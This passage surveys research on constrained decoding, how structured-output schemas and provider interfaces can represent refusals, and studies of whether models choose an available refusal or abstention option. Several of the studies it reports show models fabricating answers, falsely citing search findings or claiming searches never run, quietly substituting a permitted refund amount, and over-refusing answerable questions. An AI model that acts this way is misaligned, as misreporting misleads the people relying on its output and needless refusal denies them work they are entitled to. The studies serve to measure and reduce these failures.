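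An assistant that makes payments can use speculative mode while writing a tool call, provided the call does not run until the whole call has passed a check. Conservative mode is less safe for such an assistant than it looks, because if the solver times out on the token that begins a refund, the assistant will take some other permitted action and may send the customer a status message instead. It would be better to block the whole call and report a runtime error, which an evaluation should record separately from a refusal.

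### Missed dead ends and false ones

Most decoders in common use check less than these methods do. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* measures what a local mask misses when a small model translates sentences into graphs of their meaning. If the model writes `Patient +2`, it refers to a concept it has not introduced yet, and the graph needs at least two more concepts before it can end. A local mask permits this reference even if the token limit leaves no room for those concepts. Under the local mask, a limit of 68 tokens, enough for 90% of the reference graphs, cut off 74 of 1,132 outputs, and a limit of 78 tokens cut off 36. Other methods completed graphs for all of these sentences under the same limits, so the failures don't mean that no valid graph existed.

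A decoder can also fail to finish without ever reaching a dead end. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) generated video game scripts using a parser that ensures every partial script can still become a correct one. The finished scripts provably stop and run without errors, but the decoder isn't guaranteed to finish writing them. Over 80 runs with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, the only failures were outputs that passed 1,500 tokens, typically because the model kept repeating the same text.

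Li et al. attribute this to masking, which distorts the model's choices. When the model gets a constraint slightly wrong, the mask blocks its next step and leaves repetition as the most probable permitted continuation. They list similar reports from several JSON tools, including one that produced endless blank space until its developers limited each gap to a single space. That fix removed one loop but left others possible. Penalising repetition can also help, but it does not address the distortion. A length limit stops the loop, but shows only that this attempt did not finish.

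The same gap between what is possible and what a model will do appears in robotics. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe dead end" as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the robot's policy (the model that chooses its movements) no chance of completing the task safely. A different controller might still succeed from the same position. Likewise, if a support assistant keeps failing to write a permitted call, a different model may still be able to fulfil the request.

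A check can also make the opposite error and report a dead end where the real rules have none. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) studied a checker for the programming language TypeScript. The checker covers most of the language but not, for example, calls to functions that the program defines further down. It rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 programs that a small model had written without a mask and that compiled correctly.

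In one of these programs, the model called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards. With the mask on, the checker blocked the rest of the name after the model had written `is`, so the model completed the call as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a helper function that nothing used. The program compiled but did the wrong thing. In other runs, the same forced choice made the model loop until it hit the limit.

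Qwen2.5 32B, the best model in the study, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it, at the least random setting. This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem that masking cannot lower the probability of a permitted right answer, because the checker excluded many right answers the model was likely to write. Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a simple configuration file format for which a complete checker is feasible. The complete checker improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a two-billion-parameter one. When the researchers deliberately removed features from the checker, performance fell by as much as 97%.

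Cesario (2026) argues in *Language Models Need Some Space* that checkers for practical languages generally have to permit some invalid programs or reject some valid ones, and that excluding invalid programs should take priority. That priority is reasonable for safety, but a checker that rejects some valid programs cannot prove that a request is impossible. A system that refuses whenever such a checker blocks every option will make some false refusals, rejecting requests that had a permitted and correct answer. Business rules translated from a written manual can have the same flaw. A developer can estimate the size of the problem by running the checker on outputs already known to be valid and counting how many it rejects, as Biagiola and colleagues did. The automaton for meaning graphs accepted every reference graph in its development and test sets.

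Another remedy is to train the model to produce output the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for programs that passed the checker, and as a result 74 to 94% fewer runs exceeded the token limit. The reward did not depend on whether the programs worked, and the smaller model became less accurate without the mask.

### Backtracking, lookahead and a completion in reserve

A decoder can reach a dead end even when a permitted answer exists. It can then backtrack, as the decoder that recovered the right PyTorch function name did. To avoid dead ends, a decoder can instead look ahead and emit a token only after finding a completion that fits in the remaining space. A third method, accepting-path decoding, also looks ahead but always keeps one verified completion in reserve.

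*Structural Automata* introduces this method and compares all three. Before the first token, a procedure constructs a complete valid output, which the automaton verifies and the decoder keeps in reserve. At each step, the decoder considers the tokens that the model rates as more probable than the next token of the reserved completion, starting with the most probable. For each, it tries to construct and verify a new completion within the remaining limit. When it succeeds, it emits that token and the new completion becomes the reserve. If it succeeds for none of them, it emits the next token of the old reserve. A failed search can therefore lead the decoder to emit a less probable token, but the decoder always has a verified completion to follow.

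The three remedies produced graphs of almost the same quality. At the 68-token limit, lookahead scored 91.26 out of 100 for agreement with the reference graphs, backtracking 91.27 and accepting-path decoding 91.33, compared with 86.27 for the ordinary mask. The choice between the remedies depends more on how the application uses the output. Backtracking withdrew 567 tokens over 99 outputs, and up to 23 from a single output. Withdrawing tokens does no harm if nobody has seen the text yet, but it is unsuitable when a customer reads the text as it appears, and it cannot undo an action that has already run.

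Lookahead without a reserve depends on the search succeeding at every step. At the 68-token limit, it stopped on only one input. When the experiment withheld 75% of the new completions to imitate a poor search procedure, lookahead finished 344 of the 1,132 inputs, while accepting-path decoding finished all of them. The reserve added little running time. These results come from one fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion parameters, although the pattern was much the same on a second type of meaning graph.

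The reserved completion ensures that an assistant's output is valid, but not necessarily that it is good. With little training data, accepting-path decoding inserted placeholders into 12 of the 1,132 graphs in the development set. For a shop's assistant, the equivalent would be a refund or a message that the model had not chosen. If the format includes a refusal, the developer can make that the reserved completion at the start. The decoder would then fall back on a refusal when its search failed, if the text written so far still allowed one.

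### What a negative result establishes

Asadulaev's exact distances, the empty intersection and AGDecode's unsatisfiable formulas each prove that no permitted completion exists, provided the rules given to the checker match the real ones. A permitted completion may still exist when repeated sampling or a search for a new completion fails, a solver times out, or a loop ends at the length limit. The same is true when Collura and colleagues' estimates exceed the limit.

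Even a proof that no permitted completion exists may apply only to the text written so far. An assistant that has written 400 in the capped amount field is at a dead end, but it may have misread a request for a status message. No continuation can fix the C program with the unsafe division, but the task it was meant to solve is usually possible. A dead end partway through the output is a reason to backtrack. To justify refusing the request, the proof has to apply before the model has written anything, and the rules have to include what the customer asked for.

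For the 400-dollar refund, the assistant can run such a check in a fraction of a second because it only has to compare two numbers. It can then refuse and name the cap as the reason. When a search fails, the assistant does not know that the rules forbid the request. It can spend more time, try a different model or pass the case to a person. If it has to stop there, it should tell the customer that it did not find a permitted way to do what they asked, since a member of staff may still find one.

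## Giving refusal a place in the output format

When the shop's assistant finds that no permitted action will refund 400 dollars, it needs a place in its output to report that. The model can write a refusal inside the schema, either as a special value in an existing field or as a separate kind of object. The provider can also return the refusal in a field outside the schema, or the developer's code can issue it after checking the model's proposed action. These designs differ in who decides to refuse and in how easily the receiving program can miss the refusal.

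### An escape value in an existing field

The smallest change is to add one more permitted value to a field that the schema already has. In outline (a full schema would also state types, list the required fields and forbid others):

```json
{
  "action": {"enum": ["look_up_order", "send_status", "refund", "cannot_do"]},
  "amount": {"type": ["number", "null"], "maximum": 50}
}
```

For the broken coffee machine, the correct output is `cannot_do` with a null amount. The model makes the decision, and the receiving program gets an ordinary valid object. An older program that wasn't written to handle the new value may therefore mishandle it without reporting an error. The schema also permits contradictions, such as `cannot_do` with an amount of 40. If the program that makes payments reads only the amount, it will pay the customer 40 dollars despite the refusal.

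An escape value must never also be a valid answer. OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema, so they may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests instructing the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence in such cases. Empty parameters are risky if they can also be a correct answer. An empty list of orders, for instance, is correct for a customer who has never bought anything.

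Field order matters too, because the decoder writes from left to right. OpenAI's interface produces fields in the order the schema lists them. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude writes required fields first, then optional ones. If `amount` came before `action`, the model would have to write an amount before it could decline, and after writing 40 it would probably continue with `refund`. The field that can hold the escape value should be required and come first.

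Anthropic doesn't guarantee that listed values will keep their capitalization. Changes typically affect the first letter of a word after a space, so "Cannot refund" might come back as "Cannot Refund", and a program that looks for an exact match would miss the refusal. A value without spaces is safer, and the program should ignore case when comparing values.

The interfaces also differ in how they treat the 50-dollar cap. OpenAI accepts a `maximum` for numbers, except with fine-tuned models. Google's *Structured outputs* also accepts it, but Anthropic's interface rejects it. Most of Anthropic's software libraries remove the limit from the schema and mention it in the field's description instead, and some then check the finished object against the original schema. This looser arrangement may be safer for the shop, because the model can write 400 and the later check can turn that into a refusal,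 whereas a mask that enforced the cap could turn the same attempt into a valid refund of 40 dollars.

### A choice between an answer and a refusal

A schema can instead offer two kinds of object, one for an action and one for a refusal:

```json
{
  "result": {"anyOf": [
    {"kind": {"enum": ["action"]},
     "name": {"enum": ["look_up_order", "send_status", "refund"]},
     "amount": {"type": ["number", "null"], "maximum": 50}},
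    {"kind": {"enum": ["refusal"]},
     "rule": {"enum": ["refund_cap", "order_not_found", "other"]},
     "explanation": {"type": "string"}}
  ]}
}
```

The model still chooses whether to refuse, but a refusal now contains no amount that another program could pay out by mistake, and it can include a reason. The receiving program can identify the kind of object from its first field. In many typed languages, the compiler can also warn a developer who has handled actions but forgotten refusals. Google's guide uses the same construction for content moderation, where a `decision` is either an object describing the spam or an object summarising the harmless message.

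The schema needs the outer `result` field because OpenAI requires the outermost level to be an object, not a choice. Developers who use Zod, a popular JavaScript library, to define their schemas can break this rule by accident, because Zod translates a choice between two object types into the form that OpenAI rejects. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type, since each one makes the schema take much more computation to compile. A single choice at the top counts as one of the 16, while letting each of twenty fields be null would exceed the limit.

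The main weakness is that the model has to choose early between acting and refusing. Once it has written `action`, the mask rules out a refusal. If the model detects the problem only when it reaches the amount, it still has to write a number up to 50 or null. Letting it write an unconstrained draft first, as Reddy and colleagues did, can help it account for the cap before it chooses.

A developer might put a field for the model's reasoning ahead of `kind` for the same purpose. On Anthropic's interface, a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may itself trigger a refusal under a rule against extracting the model's internal reasoning, so Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead. None of this ensures that a model will return the refusal object when it should, so developers have to test whether it does.

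### A refusal field outside the schema

Some providers report refusals alongside the model's output. OpenAI has done so since August 2024, when it launched schema-constrained output together with a separate `refusal` field. A refused request then produces a response like this, in outline:

```json
{
  "content": null,
  "refusal": "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request.",
  "finish_reason": "stop"
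}
```

When the model complies, `content` holds an object that follows the shop's schema and `refusal` is null. The developer doesn't have to change the schema, and the mask doesn't apply to the refusal. Either the model or the provider's safety classifiers, which screen requests and outputs for harmful content, determine whether to refuse.

The current interfaces of OpenAI and Google, and those that Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes, all report this differently from an output that ran out of tokens:

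| Interface | Declined or blocked request | Token limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | `refusal` contains a message | `finish_reason` is `length` |
| OpenAI, Responses | a content item has the type `refusal` | `status` is `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` |
| Anthropic, Messages | `stop_reason` is `refusal` | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` |
| Google Cloud, Gemini | `finishReason` is `SAFETY`, `BLOCKLIST` or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | `finishReason` is `MAX_TOKENS` |

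A token-limit stop leaves an unfinished object but does not mean the model refused the request, so the program can try again with a higher limit. Anthropic notes that sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal, and recommends trying a different model. OpenAI has another stop reason, `content_filter`, for outputs that a filter cut off partway, which may also contain incomplete JSON.

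In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, refusals are successful responses with HTTP status code 200, and codes in the 400s and 500s are for failed requests. A monitoring system that counts only errors will miss every refusal. The response can name the policy area, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and give a readable explanation, but both are null when the refusal doesn't fit a named category. A refusal also overrides the schema, so a program should check the stop reason before it reads the output, and discard anything the model wrote before stopping.

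An Anthropic refusal can also hide a capacity problem. Developers can have the interface automatically retry declined requests on another model. If that model is overloaded, the interface skips the retry and returns the original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly. Refusals can therefore increase at busy times even if the requests haven't changed.

Google's finish reasons in the table describe filters that stopped the output. A blocked response can also include a `blockReason` and a readable message. In Google's newer Interactions interface, the overall status values include `completed`, `incomplete` and `failed`, but Google lists none for a refusal, so a program can't recognise a refusal from the status alone.

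The larger problem for the shop is that OpenAI and Anthropic designed these signals for safety refusals. A 400-dollar refund for a broken coffee machine is harmless, and neither provider knows about the shop's cap. The model will most likely return output that fits the schema, with `refusal` null or a normal stop reason.

Developers have found that a model can decline without filling the refusal field. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that the field was null even when the answer was an apology. In one example, GPT-4o mini, an older model, had no schema and wrote its apology as ordinary content. Under a strict schema whose only field was a whole number, an inapplicable request produced a word count of 0, again with a null `refusal`. That is a poor way to decline, because 0 is also the correct word count of an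 empty text. If the schema had a text field, the apology went there.

One participant eventually got the `refusal` field to work by asking GPT-4o how to kill someone under a schema that allowed only a population figure. The content was empty and `refusal` held an apology. But `finish_reason` was `stop`, the same value as for a successful answer, so a program that checked only the finish reason would have missed the refusal.

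OpenAI's launch announcement described the refusal field as a way to detect when the model refuses instead of producing output that matches the schema. Many developers would also call an apology inside a text field a refusal, but it matches the schema, so the refusal field stays null. A null value therefore doesn't show that the model did what the customer asked. The shop still needs a refusal option in its own schema, and its program should check both that option and the refusal field.

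### A refusal issued by code

In the remaining design, the model proposes an action and ordinary code decides what happens to it. The proposal can have a plain schema with no cap and no refusal option. The code then writes a result of its own:

```json
{
  "outcome": {"enum": ["dispatch", "clarify", "defer", "handoff", "reject"]},
  "action": {"enum": ["look_up_order", "send_status", "refund"]},
  "rule": {"type": "string"}
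}
```

These five outcomes come from *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a controller built for customer service at a financial institution. `dispatch` passes the request to the service that will carry it out, and the other four are end states in which nothing runs. In the shop, `clarify` would suit the ambiguous request from the customer with two coffee machines, and `defer` would suit a refund that has to wait because the payment service is down. For the 400 dollars, the right outcome is `handoff` if a manager can approve the sum and `reject` if nobody can. With a single refusal value, the system would handle all of these cases the same way.

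The controller first has the model read the request, the conversation so far and a catalogue of services, then name one action and the item it concerns, such as an investment fund. The model may also list up to two alternatives. Code then checks that the action and the item exist, and finds the highest-priority rule that applies. If no prohibition applies, a final named rule permits the action, so the log always contains the rule that decided the case. The controller also logs the alternatives, but never runs them when a rule blocks the first choice. For example, if a customer asks for a protected operation without permission, the controller will not offer investment advice instead.

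If the output breaks the format, the model gets one chance to correct the format but may not change its choice. After a second failure, the controller fails closed by ending in one of the four non-dispatch states. A developer can choose which one, but the software does not accept `dispatch`.

Cao and colleagues tested the controller on synthetic cases modelled on real requests. It reached exactly the right result in 97.5% of a set of 200. A model that received the same rules in its prompt and predicted the outcome itself reached 95.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model without the rules chose the right type of service in 94% of cases but the right final result in only 41%, though it had no way of knowing rules that the researchers had invented. The controller dispatched none of the 166 cases in which nothing should have run.

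The results suggest that a current model can apply a short list of rules well when given them. A stronger reason to use code is that anyone can rerun the decision from the log and get the same answer. Persuasion also can't make code drop a rule, although code can apply the rule to the wrong proposal.

The main risk is that the model replaces the requested amount with a permitted one. The code checks only the amount the model proposes, so if a customer requests 400 dollars and the model proposes 50, the cap has nothing to block. Some models made this kind of substitution in Stettler and colleagues' trials. Cao and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the rules and the customer's permissions out of the model's prompt, so the model cannot adjust its proposal to what is allowed. A shop could do the same with its cap, and could also compare the proposed amount with the amount in the customer's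 message.

A decoder can issue a refusal in much the same way when the mask is empty, but only if someone has written the code for it. Transformers raises an exception, which the calling program may catch and ignore. Other open-source systems often split the work between two programs. One, such as llguidance or XGrammar, computes the mask, and the other, such as vLLM, runs the model and returns the response. A report of an empty mask then has to get from the first program to the second without being lost.

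Developers can test the exact versions they have installed by giving them the shop's contradictory rules about the 400-dollar refund. If the calling program receives an empty string and a normal stop reason, it cannot detect the contradiction. The code around the decoder should also record whether the mask was empty before the first token or only later, when backtracking might still help.

### What a refusal should contain

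A bare `reject` can stop the receiving program, but it doesn't show the program or the customer what to do next. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (Chernov, 2026) describes a fuller record. Croissant is a standard format for describing machine learning datasets, and Chernov adds rules about what may be done with each dataset. A gate checks every request against these rules, such as a requirement that the data has passed quality control. It records the verdict, the class of refusal, the reasons, and every condition it checked, with the value it found. Chernov argues that without a list of what the gate checked, nobody can tell a refusal from a bug.

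For the 400-dollar refund, a similar record might be:

```json
{
  "outcome": "handoff",
  "rule": "refund_cap",
  "checked": {"requested": 400, "maximum": 50},
  "basis": "proved",
  "permitted_if": "a manager approves the refund"
}
```

The `basis` field is `proved` here because the cap rules out the refund. After a failed search, the field should be `suspected`. Chernov's gate also refuses when it encounters an unsupported type of comparison or a rule it can't interpret. In those cases, the record should state that the check itself failed.

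Code should fill in the first four fields. If the model writes `rule`, it can only pick from the list in the schema, but it may pick the wrong entry, and the log would then contain a false reason for an otherwise correct decision. The model can still turn the finished record into a polite message.

The last field, `permitted_if`, spares the customer a series of failed attempts. Chernov also publishes each condition in the tool's description, so that a calling program can avoid a refusal. The gate still checks every call, since a request can meet all the published conditions and still fail because of the dataset's current state. The software derives the published and enforced limits from the same document, so a copying error can't make them differ.

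If the shop publishes the 50-dollar cap, though, the model may propose a 50-dollar refund unprompted, which Cao and colleagues' design tries to prevent. It may also split the request into eight refunds of 50 dollars, so the cap has to apply to the total refunded on an order, not only to each payment.

### When the receiving program is another model

In many systems, the refusal goes to an AI agent, a model that calls tools and decides what to do with their results, and the agent may not act on it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied this in *Search Engines Never Say No*, using a search tool that normally returns its closest matches even if none contains the answer. They took 557 questions and removed every passage that could answer them from a Wikipedia index. Instead of the closest matches, they had the tool return a short refusal with the message that the search had found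 no reliable results and the index might lack the information.

Three agents, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly accepted this. Their average abstention rate, which counts answers such as "unknown", rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, abstained in under 1% of cases. It searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned.

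Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the study, barely changed either, with abstention rising from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory, which may be a reasonable response to a failed search for general knowledge, although they were right only 39% of the time. Telling these two models in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better, raising abstention to 17.3% even with the ordinary search tool.

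The wording of the refusal strongly affected how often Haiku abstained. Averaged over the two sets of questions, it abstained 28% of the time with the ordinary tool, 50% when the tool returned only a code for "no result", and 57% with the explanation. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised this to 81%. A low-confidence warning above the usual passages had almost no effect (29%). An empty list had about the same effect as the bare code.

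These are best-case figures, because the researchers already knew which questions had no answer and triggered the refusal each time. A simple automatic detector caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. The shop's cap doesn't have this detection problem.

A question-answering test can't show how an agent would treat a refused payment, but it gives some reason to tell the agent explicitly what to do next, in the refusal and in the system prompt. Code can block the 400 dollars whatever the agent does, but the agent could still tell the customer that the money is on its way. The shop should therefore also check that message against the refusal record before sending it.

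## Whether models use the refusal option

A refusal option helps only if the model chooses it when no permitted answer fits. Researchers have tested this with forms, tool choices, multiple-choice questions and simulated robots. Models often gave a substitute answer when they could have refused. How often they did so seems to depend less on their size than on their training and how the developer presented the option.

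### Filling in a form without evidence

*PhantomFill* compares three output formats on the same task. Each model sees a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the replies themselves, and must describe how people reacted. It answers in a few sentences of prose, in a JSON object whose fields all accept an escape (`insufficient_evidence` or null), or in one whose required fields have no escape. Any definite description of the reaction is a fabrication, so a simple program can score the JSON answers. A language model grades the prose.

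The test covered thirteen models, with 40 trials per format (53 for Claude Opus in JSON). The table shows the share of trials in which each model made up a reaction.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape | JSON without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
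| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that the format matters. In prose, it almost always wrote that it had no replies to go on, and it used the refusal option every time it had one. Without that option, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. The prompt asked for JSON but no mask enforced it, so the model could still have declined in prose, as Haiku did in all 40 trials and Opus did in 39 of 53. However, a program expecting JSON can't easily tell such a reply from an outage.

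The refusal option helped the open models much less. Most of them also made up a reaction when answering in prose, so the schema was not the main cause of their errors. Gemma 4 26B improved somewhat with the option, but a smaller Gemma model made up a reaction 65% of the time in prose and 92% of the time in JSON with the option available.

The test then applied a real token mask, which ruled out prose, to five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The mask permitted the escape, but all five models still fabricated in every trial. They never used the escape in the three fields that described the reaction (sentiment, main themes and a representative reply), but did use it 12 times in a fourth field, the level of controversy, typically after filling in the other three. The paper's text gives the number of these trials as 203, but its table lists 200.

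*PhantomFill* concludes that the models can produce the escape but avoid it where using it would mean giving no answer. The evidence for this is thin, because all 12 uses came from two of the five models. A simpler explanation is that permitting a token doesn't make it more probable relative to the other permitted tokens. A permitted value that was ten times as probable as the escape before masking is still ten times as probable afterwards.

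The Claude results don't follow model size, since Sonnet, the middle model, fabricated far more than Haiku or Opus. But in a second test, which used 20 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, none of the three made anything up in any format. When the form had no refusal option, Haiku and Sonnet explained the problem in prose every time, while Opus wrote a small JSON object of its own with the status `insufficient_data` and a reason. When the tickets included a transcript, the Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were not just general caution.

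GPT-5.5 again fabricated in every trial without an escape, but not in every field. It always picked a customer mood from the fixed list, but in the free-text quotation field it always wrote that no quote was available. A developer who can add only a few escape values should therefore start with the fields that accept only listed values.

Instructions did not reliably make up for a missing refusal option. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required JSON fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, in ten trials each. Phi-4, an open model, stopped fabricating and returned null in every field.

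A single researcher ran the study on synthetic English examples from two domains. The commercial models ran inside their companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. With 40 trials, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. Sonnet's rate dropped from 90% in one domain to 0% in the other, so a shop can't infer how a model will handle refund requests from how it handles social media posts.

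### Choosing a tool or choosing none

Many assistants must choose one tool from a list or decline to use any. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, used MetaTool, a public set of tool-selection problems, to test how a mask affects this choice. Each problem comes in two versions with the same user request. In one, the right tool is among ten candidates. In the other, the list has ten different tools, none of which fits, so the correct answer is "None". The prompt always mentions "None", and the mask always permits it.

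Lee drew 200 such pairs at random and gave them to three small open models, Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Lee compared free generation with masked generation. The mask restricts the words the model can use and also stops it after a single answer. To separate these effects, Lee added a condition in which the model could write anything but had to stop at the end of the first line. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

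| Model and language | "None" correct: free | "None" correct: one line | "None" correct: masked | Tool correct: free | Tool correct: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
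| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

For the smallest model in Korean, correct abstention was only 0.5 points lower with masked generation than with free generation, because stopping after one line lowered it by 20.0 points and the mask then raised it by 19.5. Across the six rows, the change from free to masked generation ranged from −29.5 to +1.5 points, with a clear loss in four rows and a clear gain in none.

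Tool selection improved in every row, by 10.1 to 62.7 points, so a developer who measured only that would conclude that the mask was a great success. The 4B model had the largest gains, mostly because its output stopped after one line. When free to continue, it often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong.

Lee found that, compared with the one-line condition, the mask turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. In 545 of these, the model's unmasked output had contained no readable answer. None of the 698 unmasked outputs was a correct abstention that the scoring had missed. Most of these corrections therefore replaced unreadable text with a readable "None", which Lee calls repair rather than better judgment. The accuracy figures imply that the mask also turned nearly 1,200 correct abstentions into wrong answers.

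Lee acknowledges a weakness in the repair account. When Lee compared whole models instead of single answers, the mask most helped the models that had made the most errors without it, whether readable or not. That could simply be because a model with more errors has more room to improve.

Lee also measured the share of first-token probability that the mask removed, which is one minus the feasible mass. In a post hoc analysis, this share strongly predicted how the mask would change an item's result when the share was above about 0.48 (interval 0.32 to 0.52), but did not predict the change below that point.

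But when the mask removes a large share of the probability, it can either repair or damage the output. Over all the no-tool items, the mask tended to help more where it removed more probability, probably because an output that begins with neither a tool name nor "None" is often unreadable. Lee looked separately at items on which a model had abstained correctly in both languages before masking. On these, the 1.7B and 4B models were more likely to stop abstaining when the mask removed more probability, while the smallest model showed no clear pattern. Low feasible mass is therefore a reason to inspect an output, but it doesn't show that the system should have refused.

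Lee predicted that the mask would destroy more correct abstentions in Korean than in English, but the results did not support this. Lee also prompted the models differently from a normal chat system, using raw text completion and including two worked examples with the answer "None" in each no-tool prompt. With a standard chat format, the same models produced far fewer unreadable outputs, so a mask would probably have less to repair in a deployed assistant.

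### An option the decoder cannot reach

In Lee's tests, the mask always permitted the right answer. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a fault in which the mask blocked it. Their company's assistant had to search for information with tools and then report it as JSON that followed a schema. Without the schema, all seven models they tested called a tool in every trial. When the researchers turned on the schema as well, the six open models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still did so every time.

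The JSON constraint blocked tool calls, at least for the Qwen models. Their tool calls begin with an angle bracket, which can't begin a JSON object, so the mask removed it. The models filled in the report anyway. One returned empty lists, another wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in place of real findings, and some set the `need_search` field to true without searching.

Requiring a tool call through the interface's own setting, simplifying the schema, and fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples all had no effect. Fine-tuning changes the model's token probabilities, but the mask then sets those of forbidden tokens to zero. Li and colleagues solved the problem by running the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools. The tool-call rate rose from 0% to 100%, and all the reports still matched the schema.

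The same fault could prevent a refusal. If the shop's assistant has to refuse by calling a tool named `decline`, and a schema applies to the whole output, the mask may block the call. Before attributing a lack of refusals to the model, a developer should run a complete refusal through the mask and check that it allows every token.

### Questions with no right answer on the list

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Models could reason step by step, then choose one of the remaining options or answer ABSTAIN. The prompt instructed them to abstain if no option was valid and listed the scoring as four points for a correct answer, minus one for an invalid choice and zero for abstaining.

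All nine models sometimes chose an invalid option, from 9.9% of the time for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5 did so in 11.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%. Because some of these errors might come from models that could not solve the problem, Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in every run when the right option was present. The error rates fell only slightly, to between 8.6% and 45.5%, so a model that can find the right answer may still pick a wrong one when the right one is missing.

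The models did worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The two question sets also differ in other ways, including the number of options, so the subject may not fully explain the gap. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a similar weakness when sources contradicted each other. Most of its 13 models did not choose "Can't be answered" in the majority of cases, even though they had too little information to settle the conflict.

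### Robots that always move

Some systems have no explicit refusal output. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a model can come closest to refusing by keeping the arm still. Its training examples all pair an instruction with a movement, and developers often delete the moments when the robot was still.

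Six models each received an empty instruction 200 times in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. The robot moved in every trial. Five of the models completed one of the tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials, depending on the model.

Two of the models also received impossible commands, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither ever held still, and they completed some other task, the physical equivalent of a substitute answer, in 61% and 73% of trials. Both were good at following instructions they could carry out. When Jang and colleagues asked for a different task in the same scene, the models completed it in 92% and 96% of trials. The instruction therefore affected which task the robot did, but not whether it started one.

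### Why the results differ

These studies show that a model may ignore an available refusal option, but the rates they report vary widely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to contradict *PhantomFill*. Moon gave trivia questions to open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, about the same size as the ones that never used the escape in the fields that mattered. The prompt stated that an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 75% likely to be correct. On average, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

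But the models' refusals did not depend on how likely they were to be right. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain much more often, but it lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points. When Moon told them always to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so at a 91% refusal rate they were declining many that they could have answered. A high refusal rate is therefore no better evidence of good judgment than a low one, and a test needs both questions that the model should answer and questions that it should refuse.

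Model size explains little of the variation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose an invalid option in 11.0% of Kim and Jung's mathematics questions, about the same as GPT-5, but nearly a quarter of its responses were unusable, so this figure may make it look better than it is. Larger models tended to use the escape option more in *PhantomFill*, but Sonnet is a clear exception. In Lee's study, the 4B model lost fewer correct abstentions than the 1.7B model, though three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

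The way a prompt offers the refusal probably matters more. Moon's extra line presented "I abstain" as one of only two possible replies. In *PhantomFill*, the refusal option was one value in each of several fields, and all the other values described a reaction. Kim and Jung found that explicitly telling Gemini 3.0 Flash that every option might be wrong cut its errors from 31.2% to 9.1% on questions it could reliably solve. Raising the penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points had almost no effect. Similarly, Chandradevan and colleagues' search agents abstained more often when the tool suggested answering "unknown".

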